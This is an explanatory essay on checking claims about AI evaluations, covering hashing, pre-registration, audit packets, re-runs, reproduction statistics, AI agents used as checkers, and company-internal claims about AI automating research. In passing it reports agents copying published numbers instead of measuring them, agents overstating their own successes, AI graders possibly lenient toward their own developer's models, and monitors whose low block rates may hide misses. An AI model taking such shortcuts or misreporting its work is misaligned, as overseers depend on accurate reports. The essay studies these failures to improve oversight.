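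2. Compute the digest of the manifest. This one string now covers every file on the list.
3. Publish the string somewhere that records the date and that the operator can't edit, such as a public registry.
4. Release the files, then or later.
5. Readers recompute the digests and compare. A mismatch means that somebody has changed a file.

*Pre-registration* applies the same idea to a plan. Before testing, the operator writes down the claim, the tasks, the harness version, the number of runs, the scoring rule, the grounds for excluding a run and the result that would count as failure. The operator then deposits the plan with a date, runs the test and reports every departure from it. If publishing the plan would reveal the tasks, the operator can publish its digest first and the plan afterwards.

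A trustworthy date can be hard to get. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, needed to prove when they had frozen their plan in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. They had marked one event with a simple tag that stores no creation time, so their reviewers refused to certify a starting date. The reviewers accepted a starting date two reviews later, after the team had switched to tags that store a time. That time normally comes from the user's own computer, so a sceptic would still want the date recorded in an outside registry.

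A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since somebody sealed it, but not that its contents were true, because an invented log can be hashed too. It also doesn't show that the packet is complete, since the manifest lists only the files the operator included. Pre-registration has similar gaps. An operator can run the test in private and register the plan afterwards, or seal ten conflicting predictions and reveal only the one that came true. A registry that shows all of an author's entries makes the second method much harder.

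### A team that observed itself

Zhou and Yu work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and use language models to help produce research papers. They built a system that records where each number and sentence in a paper came from, then measured how well their own team followed it. This put them in much the same position as a developer that tests its own agent.

They fixed three roles in advance. An *operator* (here, whoever produces the research) works on the project. An *observer* reads and measures the work but may not change it. An *adjudicator* settles disputes, though never about a sample that the adjudicator produced. They also defined 21 measures before the observation began, wrote down what each would fail to detect, and agreed on four codes for missing data:

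| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MISSING | Somebody should have collected the value and didn't |
| NA | The measure doesn't apply here |
| PENDING | The work is still in progress |
| INVALID | The value failed a check and can't be used |

Nobody may drop a code or replace it with a zero. If a measure has nothing to count, its result is "undefined", never 100%. These rules would suit AI evaluations, because an empty cell in a results table can hide a run that crashed, one that nobody attempted, or one whose result the author disliked.

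The project under observation compared several years of guidelines for provincial research programmes. The team pre-registered a test with a stopping rule and sealed both before reading the data for the final years. A script then applied the rule and returned "No-Go". The team halted the project and withdrew the claim that the test was supposed to support. The only result it has published is the test's verdict.

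The authors say that with one team and no control group, they can't show that the system improves research. They also grade all their measurements as provisional. These admissions are the most convincing part of the paper because the authors had good reason to want to show that the system works.

Some of those measurements are unflattering. All 167 claims in their register had evidence attached, but when the team examined a sample of 30, it judged the evidence sufficient for only 10. A reader who knew only that every claim had evidence attached would think the paper was well supported.

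The team later prepared a second packet so that a person could judge the sample again. It passed every machine check, but the checks tested only whether the packet matched its sealed source. The team withdrew it before anyone recorded a decision. Its cards contained unfilled placeholders, and file locations instead of the quoted evidence, so no adjudicator could have used them to reach a judgement. Under a rule added afterwards, a reviewer who knows nothing about the project must first complete a judgement using one card. A researcher working alone could copy this by asking a friend to trace one number through the packet before releasing it.

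Zhou and Yu call their remaining conflict "structural and irreducible" because in a single team the same role both produces work and rules on it. They had models from other companies review the work, which they describe as a counterweight to the conflict and not an escape from it. Outsiders would be a better counterweight. They say that a third party can recompute every main measure, but they promise to deposit the data and code only on publication, so readers of the preprint have to wait for them.

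### Three experts and one workbook

Zheng (2026), an independent researcher in Hangzhou, is a closer parallel to the lone AI researcher. Zheng's *StrictPRMBench* examines process reward models, which score each step of an AI's mathematical reasoning. To pick the best of 32 answers, software combines each answer's step scores into one number, for instance by multiplying them or taking their geometric mean. Zheng deleted a step from one answer and checked whether the software then picked a different answer. On average, the pick changed 9.6 percentage points more often with multiplication than with the geometric mean.

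An earlier version of the work also claimed support from three independent experts. The project's archive held a completed workbook for each expert, but an April 2026 audit found that the three files were byte-for-byte identical, including the choices on all 40 cards. Even experts who agreed on every card wouldn't produce identical files by accident. Zheng concluded that the archive supports at most one expert, withdrew the claim of three and excluded the exercise from the evidence. The audit stays in the packet. Zheng also notes that the duplicates don't rule out an independent study, but the surviving files can't establish that one took place.

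Three experts in perfect agreement would have looked like strong support in a results table. Anyone with the files can compare their digests in seconds to see whether the files are identical.

Checking the archive also exposed problems with other claims. Zheng had reported a significant result for a larger model on 600 questions from two benchmarks, but the archive held usable records for only 143 questions from one, and the result on those was not significant (*p* = 0.125). The paper described the test software as replacing the lowest-scoring answer, but the code replaced the last one on the list. Some of the scripts for reproducing the results only printed saved tables, so running them would have returned the published numbers without testing them.

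Anyone with an ordinary computer can use the current packet to recompute the main results from the recorded choices. But the packet lacks the step scores for the edited answers in the main test, so nobody can use it to try a new way of combining scores in that test. Zheng acknowledges that the checksums used to seal such files "establish file identity, not scientific validity."

### Faults that a score doesn't reveal

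In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) set out to check whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They edited the questions, making some changes that should alter a model's answer and some that shouldn't, and looked at whether the scores moved accordingly. While testing two small open models, they kept finding faults in their own software, each of which had produced numbers that looked fit to publish.

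| Fault | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An edit had no effect | The software changed the answer labels, but the scorer built its prompts from separate code and never used the change | The exact prompts |
| The scorer couldn't read the answers | A text-matching rule understood only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | Raw outputs |
| The scorer broke the benchmark's rules | A score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness, but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype | Scorer code and the benchmark's instructions |
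| The error margins ignored pairing | The analysis resampled the original and edited questions separately, although they belonged in pairs | Analysis code |
| The measure didn't suit the benchmark | A fair model should ignore a change in a person's ethnicity, but the measure rewarded models that reacted | A statement of what a good result looks like |

Li and colleagues introduced one of these faults themselves during a repair. The new scorer looked only at the 50 most likely next tokens, which usually didn't include the two labels it needed. When the labels were missing, it defaulted to the most common answer, so the model seemed very stable when the researchers reworded the questions. They noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual scores.

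They now propose six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, which they say was inevitable because they had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. The paper is one case study and does not show how common such faults are elsewhere.

Their most useful suggestion for an audit packet is a history of the bugs. For each one, the author records:

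1. a name and type;
2. when and how somebody found it;
3. which results it affected;
4. what the wrong numbers looked like;
5. whether it was there from the start or came in with a repair;
6. the fix, with a test that fails on the old code;
7. how far the main result moved;
8. whether any of the problem remains.

For a complicated harness, an empty list should concern readers more than one with entries, because it probably means that nobody looked. Authors may still worry that the entries make them look careless.

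### Leaked tasks and legitimate secrets

Publishing the whole packet at once can make later test scores less reliable. AI companies train their models on text from the web, so a later model may have seen the published tasks and answers, and its score would then partly measure memory. Transcripts carry the same risk, since each one contains the task and often a solution. This is a good reason to hold back tasks from a benchmark that people want to keep using, but not to hold back the run log, the costs or the statement of interests, which contain no answers.

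Some material should stay private for longer, such as customers' data, trade secrets, unfixed security holes and questions about biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Zhou and Yu plan to release the web address, retrieval date and digest of each source document that they had no right to republish.

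An operator can combine these methods in a staged release:

| Stage | What the operator releases | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| With the claim | The claim, settings, harness, run log, costs, interests and a few sample tasks, plus digests of everything held back | Anyone |
| Soon afterwards | The remaining tasks, transcripts and grades, under a confidentiality agreement | An outside checker, who publishes what they saw and concluded |
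| On a date fixed in advance, such as the benchmark's retirement | Everything that is no longer sensitive | Anyone, using the digests from the first stage |

The digests make the delay tolerable, because the operator can't rewrite the transcripts while everyone waits. The last stage also needs a fixed date, or it may never come. Short secrets need extra care. If the hidden answer is "B", anyone can hash A, B, C and D and see which digest matches. Adding a long random string to each answer before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator keeps the string and releases it later.

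Confidential testing can keep each side's secrets from the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial by AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both parties approved the test code, and the hardware confirmed that the approved code was running. AVERI's encrypted questions and the model's encrypted weights then entered a sealed computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

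The trial suggests that an evaluator can test a private model without revealing the test questions to the developer. But AVERI reported its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so the public didn't learn how safe the model is.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes related tools. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A developer could use one to show that the model customers now use has the same weights as the one an auditor tested. Secure hardware could also issue a certificate for the tested system, to be stored in a public registry. Either tool would help prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, when Meta advertised one model with another model's score, but neither would improve a bad test.

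### When a thick packet passes for proof

Staged release does nothing about readers who are too easily impressed. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, argue that verifiability can undermine accountability. A reader who sees hundreds of files, each with its digest, may assume that somebody has checked them, when often nobody has. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that people have only partly verified its statements, although the ledger links every one of them to a file. Its author used AI assistants for the software, analysis and drafting. Such help makes a thick packet easy to produce, so thickness is no longer much evidence of care.

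The author can help by stating which items an outsider has checked, which only a script has checked, and which nobody has. Most readers will still have an hour at best, so the packet should be useful within that time. An hour is enough to recompute the main score from the grades for each task, compare the run log with the costs, and read some transcripts.

Even a few transcripts can reveal a common problem. If 20% of an agent's claimed successes came from shortcuts, a random sample of ten successful transcripts would include at least one shortcut 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 5% did, a sample of ten would include one 40% of the time, and a sample of thirty would include one 79% of the time. The reader has to draw the sample, because an operator could select only transcripts without shortcuts.

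## Reproduction rigs and what a successful re-run shows

Transcripts can show how an agent earned its score, but someone has to rerun the test to learn whether it would earn the same score again. A *reproduction rig* (the term isn't standard yet) is a packaged setup that lets an outsider do this. A complete rig contains the exact version of the code, a container (a file that recreates the operator's software environment on another machine), the data, access to the same model, a single command that starts the test, and the expected result with a tolerance. Most of these files belong in the audit packet anyway, so the extra work is making them run on an outsider's computer.

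Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, measured how much this work helps. They had an AI agent turn the released code of 36 machine-learning papers into bundles of repaired code, installation scripts, launch commands and a written guide. Other agents then tried to reproduce 1,029 published measurements, once from the original release and once from the bundle. The bundles raised the average success rate from 76.4% to 92.6%. Wang and colleagues were testing their own system, and they used only measurements that people had already reproduced, so neither percentage describes papers in general. They started with 1,463 measurements and excluded 183 for which people got an incompatible number and 251 for which people could not complete the experiment.

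The tolerance needs some thought, because an operator who wants every re-run to succeed can simply set a wide one. Wang and colleagues calculated theirs from five separate runs by people:

*tolerance = 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 3.04 × s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, and 2.776 is the value from Student's *t*-distribution that gives 95% coverage with five runs. Wang and colleagues also set the tolerance to at least 1% of the average score. If *s* is 2 points, a new score can land 6.1 points either side of the average and still count as a success. Thirty runs with the same spread would cut that to about 4.2 points. When they switched from 95% to 80% coverage, the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash with the original code fell from 68% to 48%.

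### A ladder of checks

Running the rig is one of four checks an outsider can make. Checks further down the table reuse less of the operator's work and usually cost more.

| Check | What the outsider does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Grades the saved outputs again | Arithmetic mistakes, altered tables and, with a new scorer, wrong grades | Unreported runs, a lucky run, faults in the harness |
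| Re-run | Runs the operator's rig from the start | Invented results, a lucky run, code that doesn't match the paper | Any fault built into the rig |
| Re-implementation | Builds a new harness and scorer from the written description and uses the same tasks | Faults and undisclosed tricks in the operator's code | Leaked or hand-picked tasks, and mistakes in the description itself |
| Replication on new tasks | Tests the same claim on tasks the operator never saw | Memorised answers, a harness tuned to the old tasks | Tasks that don't measure the claimed ability, and scorer faults if the old scorer stays |

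A re-run can catch basic problems. The released code for one paper in Wang and colleagues' collection gave all 10,000 test images the same label and produced an error measure of 8.9, while the paper reported 2.3. With the labels repaired, an agent got 2.29.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has its own names for some of these checks. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, *repeatability* means that researchers can get their own result again, *reproducibility* means that an independent group can get it with the author's files, and *replicability* means that an independent group can get it with files it developed completely independently. An outsider's re-run is therefore a reproduction, and a re-implementation is a replication. ACM has no separate word for re-scoring. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match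 other fields, so a paper that earned a "Results Replicated" badge before May 2020 may have passed only what ACM now calls reproduction.

ACM conferences award three groups of badges. "Artifacts Available" means the files are in a public archive, and "Artifacts Evaluated" means reviewers judged them to be documented, complete and usable. Only "Results Validated" means somebody else obtained the result. For that badge, *Available Badges*, a sysartifacts guide to these awards, requires reviewers only to get results consistent with the main claims, within an allowed tolerance and on a setup like the authors'.

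Badges also go out of date. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, looked at papers whose files had earned the "Reusable" version of the second badge about a year earlier. About half no longer met ACM's requirements, because files were missing, programs didn't run or the instructions were inadequate.

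### A rig that reproduces its own mistake

Suppose an operator tests an agent on 100 arithmetic problems. The scorer should compare the agent's final answer with the answer key, but it searches the whole reply for the right number. The agent solves 62 problems. On eight others, it mentions the right number but settles on a wrong one. The scorer passes all 70, and the operator honestly reports 70%.

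The operator then releases an excellent rig. Two outsiders run it and get 69% and 71%. Both results are within the tolerance, so the paper earns a badge for reproduced results, although the true score is 62%. More re-runs would only increase readers' confidence in the wrong score.

Wang and colleagues have a formula that shows why. They write a measured score as

*Y = μ + D + ε*

where *μ* is the score that a faithful test would give on average, *D* is a constant shift caused by doing the test differently from its description, and *ε* is random variation. In the example, *μ* is 62 and *D* is 8. Averaging many runs shrinks the effect of *ε* but leaves *D* as it was.

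Testing the agent on 100 new problems wouldn't reveal a fault in the scorer either if the outsider kept using the same one. Somebody has to write another scorer or grade the replies by hand, and the saved replies are enough for this. Re-scoring is the cheapest check, and it can find a fault that any number of re-runs with the old scorer would miss. An outsider with a limited budget should write a new scorer before paying for a re-run.

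Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe a similar real case. One paper's authors told checkers to rebuild a table from saved experimental results. Three AI agents did only that. Another agent, which had no instructions, traced the numbers back to the program that had generated the data. The table came out as published, but the program used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The first three agents missed this because they followed the authors' instructions.

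A correct rig can also reproduce a fragile conclusion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to recompute the original estimates of ten studies from a leading management journal, and succeeded with all ten. The agents then repeated each analysis with other choices that a separate agent had judged valid, such as a different set of control variables. In two of the studies, none of these alternatives kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result. Human experts might dispute whether some of the alternatives were valid, but a re-run alone could not have shown whether the results depended on the author's choices, because it repeats those choices.

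### When a re-run counts as a failure

A lower score on a re-run isn't necessarily a failure. It should count as one only if all of these hold:

1. The outsider used the specified model, code, tasks and budget, and the test finished.
2. Somebody fixed the tolerance or statistical test before the outsider saw the new score.
3. The new score falls outside it.
4. The outsider has looked for mistakes in the new run and found none that would explain the gap.

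If the first condition fails, the re-run is blocked and the evidence for the original score is unchanged. The last condition matters because checkers make mistakes too. Dong and colleagues mention a public reproduction challenge whose organisers had to withdraw an accusation against a paper because the checker had compared running times in different units. A re-run that scores much higher than the original also fails, since it too suggests that the outsider ran a different test.

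Suppose the operator reports 70% on 100 tasks and an outsider gets 62%. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce:

*z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, *p* is their average and *n* is the number of tasks in each run. The denominator is √(2 × 0.66 × 0.34/100), or about 0.067, so *z* is 0.08/0.067, or about 1.2. Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. If the system's true success rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about 23% of the time.

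This result is inconclusive, so the operator shouldn't claim it as a confirmation. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from 5 points in the outsider's favour to 21 points in the operator's. With 500 tasks and the same two percentages, *z* is about 2.7, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time.

This test treats the two runs as if each had drawn its own tasks. When both used the same tasks, a *paired* test is better, because a hard task is hard for both runs and its difficulty cancels out. The paired test for right-or-wrong grades, McNemar's test, looks only at tasks where the runs disagreed. Say that both runs solved 60 of the 100 tasks, only the original run solved another 10, and only the re-run solved another 2. The scores are still 70% and 62%, but now

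*z = (10 − 2) / √(10 + 2) ≈ 2.3*

and the gap is unlikely to be chance. If the original run had instead solved 18 tasks that the re-run missed, and missed 10 that it solved, *z* would be only 1.5. The outsider can't tell these cases apart from the percentages, which is another reason for operators to release the grade for each task.

Even a clear failure to reproduce a result doesn't show why it happened. For example, if the operator published the best of ten equally valid runs, a re-run will usually score lower even though the rig is sound.

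### What stops re-runs of closed models

Many re-runs end before any statistical test. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen seemed to come with everything an outsider would need, but only five could be run. The team repeated those five up to 30 times each, with a limit of $500 per paper, and reproduced two in part and none in full.

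One of the five papers reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 re-runs, Angermeir and colleagues got a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. Chance can't explain the gap, but the paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used. The team had to pick one, so the re-run doesn't meet the first condition for a failure. The gap may come from a mistake in the original study or from a difference between the models tested.

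Even a paper that names the version may soon be impossible to re-run. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight model variants tested a month after the measurements. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that peer review and publication can take up much of a commercial model's supported life. It recommends that journals require the full version name, just as they require the lot number of a drug. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI promises not to do this to its dated versions, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well it keeps that promise.

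Randomness is a problem even when the model is still available. In 30 runs of the same test of whether GPT-3.5 could find security flaws, its precision (the share of its warnings that were right) ranged from 50% to 82%. The published figure of 75% falls inside that range, but this is a weak success because almost any figure likely to be reported would too.

Most of the re-runs in Angermeir and colleagues' study cost $30 to $40 for the whole set, which a lone researcher can afford. Testing the newest agents costs far more. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000, and few outsiders will spend that much to check somebody else's result.

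Once a model is no longer available, an outsider can still re-score its saved outputs. Testing the model's successor may be worthwhile, but it is a different experiment. An operator can guard against this loss of access by also running the test on a model with openly available weights, which outsiders can keep.

### Agents that check other people's work

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of re-running a study, because most of that work is installing and debugging software. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could reproduce results from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one central result, a tolerance and a computing budget in advance, then gave four agents one attempt each with whatever the paper's authors had released.

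The best agent on each group of papers reproduced 41% of the results when the papers came with code, data and trained models, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code from the paper's description. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts overall. They seldom ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of the budget. The agents' most common mistake was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.

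With only about 33 papers in each group, some of these differences could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% in the first group to 27% in the second, which gives a *z* of 1.2. Its fall to 12% on the papers without code gives a *z* of 2.7.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against the paper. In 76 attempts the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' errors from differences in hardware or luck, because no person repeated the experiments on the same machines. Stronger agents may also do much better. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 89% of Wang and colleagues' measurements from the original code, but that set was easier because people had already reproduced every result in it.

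The agents' reports of their own successes were unreliable, with some too high and others too low. Together they claimed 128 successes, but the grader found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and was credited with 27. The grader was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5. It read the logs and sometimes recalculated scores from saved files but never repeated an experiment, so its work counts on the ladder as re-scoring the agents' re-runs.

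Dong and colleagues tried agents in a more practical setting, the STAI-X 2026 conference, where accepted papers had to pass a check before publication. Authors first explained in a checklist how to run their code and what it could reproduce. Agents then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

The agents failed to produce output for 85 of the 133 items. For 68 of those, they judged that the authors had nothing to fix, often because the authors had already explained the limitation. Three of the 48 items that did run still needed a correction or an explanation. The agents also marked 68 items as too expensive to reproduce in full, but this is a different group, because six of them had problems the authors needed to address.

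The reviewers raised 20 problems with ten papers and eventually closed all of them. This helped the conference, because all ten teams updated their code. But the closures don't show that the 36 papers' results are right, or even that anyone reproduced them. The reviewers closed six of the problems after an agent confirmed only that the teams had supplied the missing code.

The checks were not very repeatable. When Dong and colleagues ran the same check three times on 39 items from those ten papers, the agents asked for author action on 22, 25 and 21 of them. With blank checklists, the agents asked for action on 28, 29 and 27. Authors' explanations therefore reduced the number of requests, which is reasonable when the explanations are true but also lets an author with something to hide influence the check.

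### Whether the checking agent is independent

An AI company sells the agents that may soon check its claims, and it trains them to be more or less strict. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Wang and colleagues, who had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude check the same results for cheating. Each could void a result that matched the published number if, for example, the agent under test had copied the number instead of measuring it. The table covers attempts that started from the original code.

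| Agent under test | Results that matched | Voided by Codex | Voided by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

Claude looks very lenient with the two newest Claude models. But it was also more lenient with Gemini than Codex was, and it treated the older Sonnet 4.6 about as strictly as it treated Gemini, so simple favouritism doesn't explain all four rows. Claude may instead fail to notice the kinds of shortcut that the newest Claude models take, which would be almost as bad for someone relying on the check.

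Two people then reviewed 818 outcomes from eight of the papers and found 39 that should be voided. Codex had missed 8 of them and Claude had missed 15, and each had voided 4 valid results. These totals combine all the models under test, so we can't tell from them whether Claude was especially lenient with Claude models. We also can't tell how Codex would treat OpenAI's models, because the study didn't test any. Some of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini.

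Several checks by one company's agents also add less evidence than they seem to, and ten agreeing reports might be little stronger than one. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same financial data and the same six hypotheses. The agents disagreed with one another, as human researchers do, but they tried a narrower range of methods, and the Opus and Sonnet models each favoured certain methods. In trial runs where the agents weren't isolated, some found and copied others' output.

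An operator that has its own model check its own results is still doing first-party evaluation, even if the checker is a separate program. It is better for an outsider to choose a checking agent from a company with no stake in the claim, keep the agent's full log, and grade a random sample of its verdicts by hand. Salunkhe and colleagues went further and had people grade all 396 attempts that got started, without seeing the AI grader's scores. The grader's verdicts on which results had been reproduced agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean no false alarms or missed cases. That is accurate enough for sorting many papers, but not for condemning a single one without a person checking the evidence.

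## Claims that only the developer can measure

To check a result, an outsider needs saved outputs to grade or a system to run, and some claims come with neither. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Outsiders didn't see that work, and nobody can recreate the conditions under which it was done.

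Outsiders can't measure claims about a system only its developer can run, such as an unreleased model. They also can't measure claims about what happens inside the company, such as how much of its code AI writes or how many faults its monitors catch. The operator could release an audit packet, but it would contain only records the operator had made and selected. A full packet for the 26% would also include employees' messages and plans for future models, which no company is likely to publish. A reproduction rig doesn't help either, because there is no test to rerun. At best, an outsider could regrade a sample of the records on the company's premises, which would catch bad grading but not missing records.

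Many of the claims made in 2026 that only developers could measure were about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that public benchmarks can't reveal this effect and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in its report *When AI Builds AI* that the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by those companies.

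### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic describes its measure, the R&D Automation Index, as a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and monitors the AI, which does most of the task itself.

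Anthropic collected internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The models rated under 1% of it at AL4 in February and 26% in August. By August, they rated more than 90% at AL3 or AL4 and none at AL5.

A share of "the work" needs a unit. A hundred small bug fixes outweigh the design of one training run if the index counts tasks, but may not if it counts hours. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" is also vague. A researcher who writes a one-paragraph prompt and then corrects the agent six times could fit either level.

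About 64% of the work is at AL3, so where the raters draw that line matters a lot. If they wrongly moved one AL3 task in ten up a level, about 7 of the 26 points would be false. Claude may well judge Claude leniently, as the cheating checks by Wang and colleagues suggested.

Leniency can't easily explain the rise, though. A rater that labels one AL3 task in ten as AL4 would have done so in February too, yet it found almost no AL4 work then. The growth in AL4 work is therefore more credible than the level, unless there was very little AL3 work in February or Anthropic changed the rater or the kinds of record between the two months.

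Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic could reduce the risks of using AI as the evaluator by having outsiders rate a few hundred records without seeing Claude's ratings. It could then publish how often the two sets of ratings matched while keeping the records private.

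Other figures in the announcement have similar gaps. Mint reports that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August, but the rate would also be low if the monitor missed most dangerous actions. Anthropic estimated that 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work, but it measured only one week in July.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's claim depends more on a definition. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

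The word "can" in the definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completed one such task in five would arguably qualify. The definition also doesn't limit how much human direction the system can receive. OpenAI does report that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. But those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and the figure excludes failed tasks. For example, if agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks and needed help with 33 of those 60, they completed only 27 of the 100 without help.

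An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding them is reasonable, but it probably removes many open-ended tasks, because their outcomes are harder to judge.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation now gets 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It counts eight hours of agent running time as a workday, so an agent that repeats a mistake for eight hours counts as much as one that solves the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI adds that overall research progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, and that people still set the priorities.

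### Which number each company would prefer

OpenAI had an interest in meeting the September deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the deadline in October 2025, and the company then decided by its own measurements that it had succeeded.

Whether a high or low estimate of Claude's abilities serves Anthropic's interest depends on the document. In its February risk report, a low estimate of Claude's research ability supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already maxed out most of its autonomy tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to make clear that one of the 16 had never directly given the reassuring answer.

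A high estimate was more useful to Anthropic by September. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that the company was preparing to go public, and a model that helps build its successor attracts investors. Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just called for a slowdown, and rapid automation strengthens his case. But a figure that suggested humans had lost control would have been bad for business. The result, "26% led, nothing fully autonomous", suited the company well, although that doesn't make it wrong.

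*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes some measures that depend less on a rater's judgement. One is capital's share of research spending, roughly the fraction spent on computers rather than salaries. An accountant could check this from the company's books, but it would also rise for reasons other than automation, such as more expensive chips.

### Agents graded by the people who asked the question

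Outsiders can't observe a company's research, but they can give its models research to do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, which the team calls a *shadow evaluation*. The team gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers' own authors then graded the agent's answers as if reviewing them for the conference.

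The design prevents the agent from looking up the answer, which nobody has published, and uses graders who have spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

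Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. Each had five days, later extended to six. One research question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles what the model was built to handle.

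The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers failed. The personas paper got 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the tables paper got 1 ("strong reject"). The agents started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small and weak experiments, and then wrote up negative results. They kept revising after bad reviews from AI tools but never started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

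Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents some help by repairing a fault in the harness, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. They also reran the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw most of the same failures. A poor choice of harness is therefore a less likely explanation for the failures, though they spent less time refining the second harness.

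Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could answer three-quarters of such questions would still fail two in a row about 6% of the time. The low scores are more informative than the count, since neither paper came close to acceptance. The study also had no human comparison group working to the same deadline. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic deliberately limits it on advanced AI research.

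The graders had a stake too. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Several co-wrote the study, and Stephan Rabanser belonged to both its core team and the group that wrote the original tables paper. The team discloses that some core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. It released reviews and logs so that readers could disagree, but held back the detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished.

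Because of that stake, the study's most credible finding is the one that favours the agents. The sceptical team reported that the agents didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could decide for itself which experiments were worth running. The poor grades don't refute the companies' claims, because OpenAI claims success at well-defined tasks and an agent at AL4 still has a human supervisor.

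### Admissions and what they cost

Lawyers have long given extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest because people seldom invent facts that hurt them, but this reasoning applies only when the statement would actually harm the speaker.

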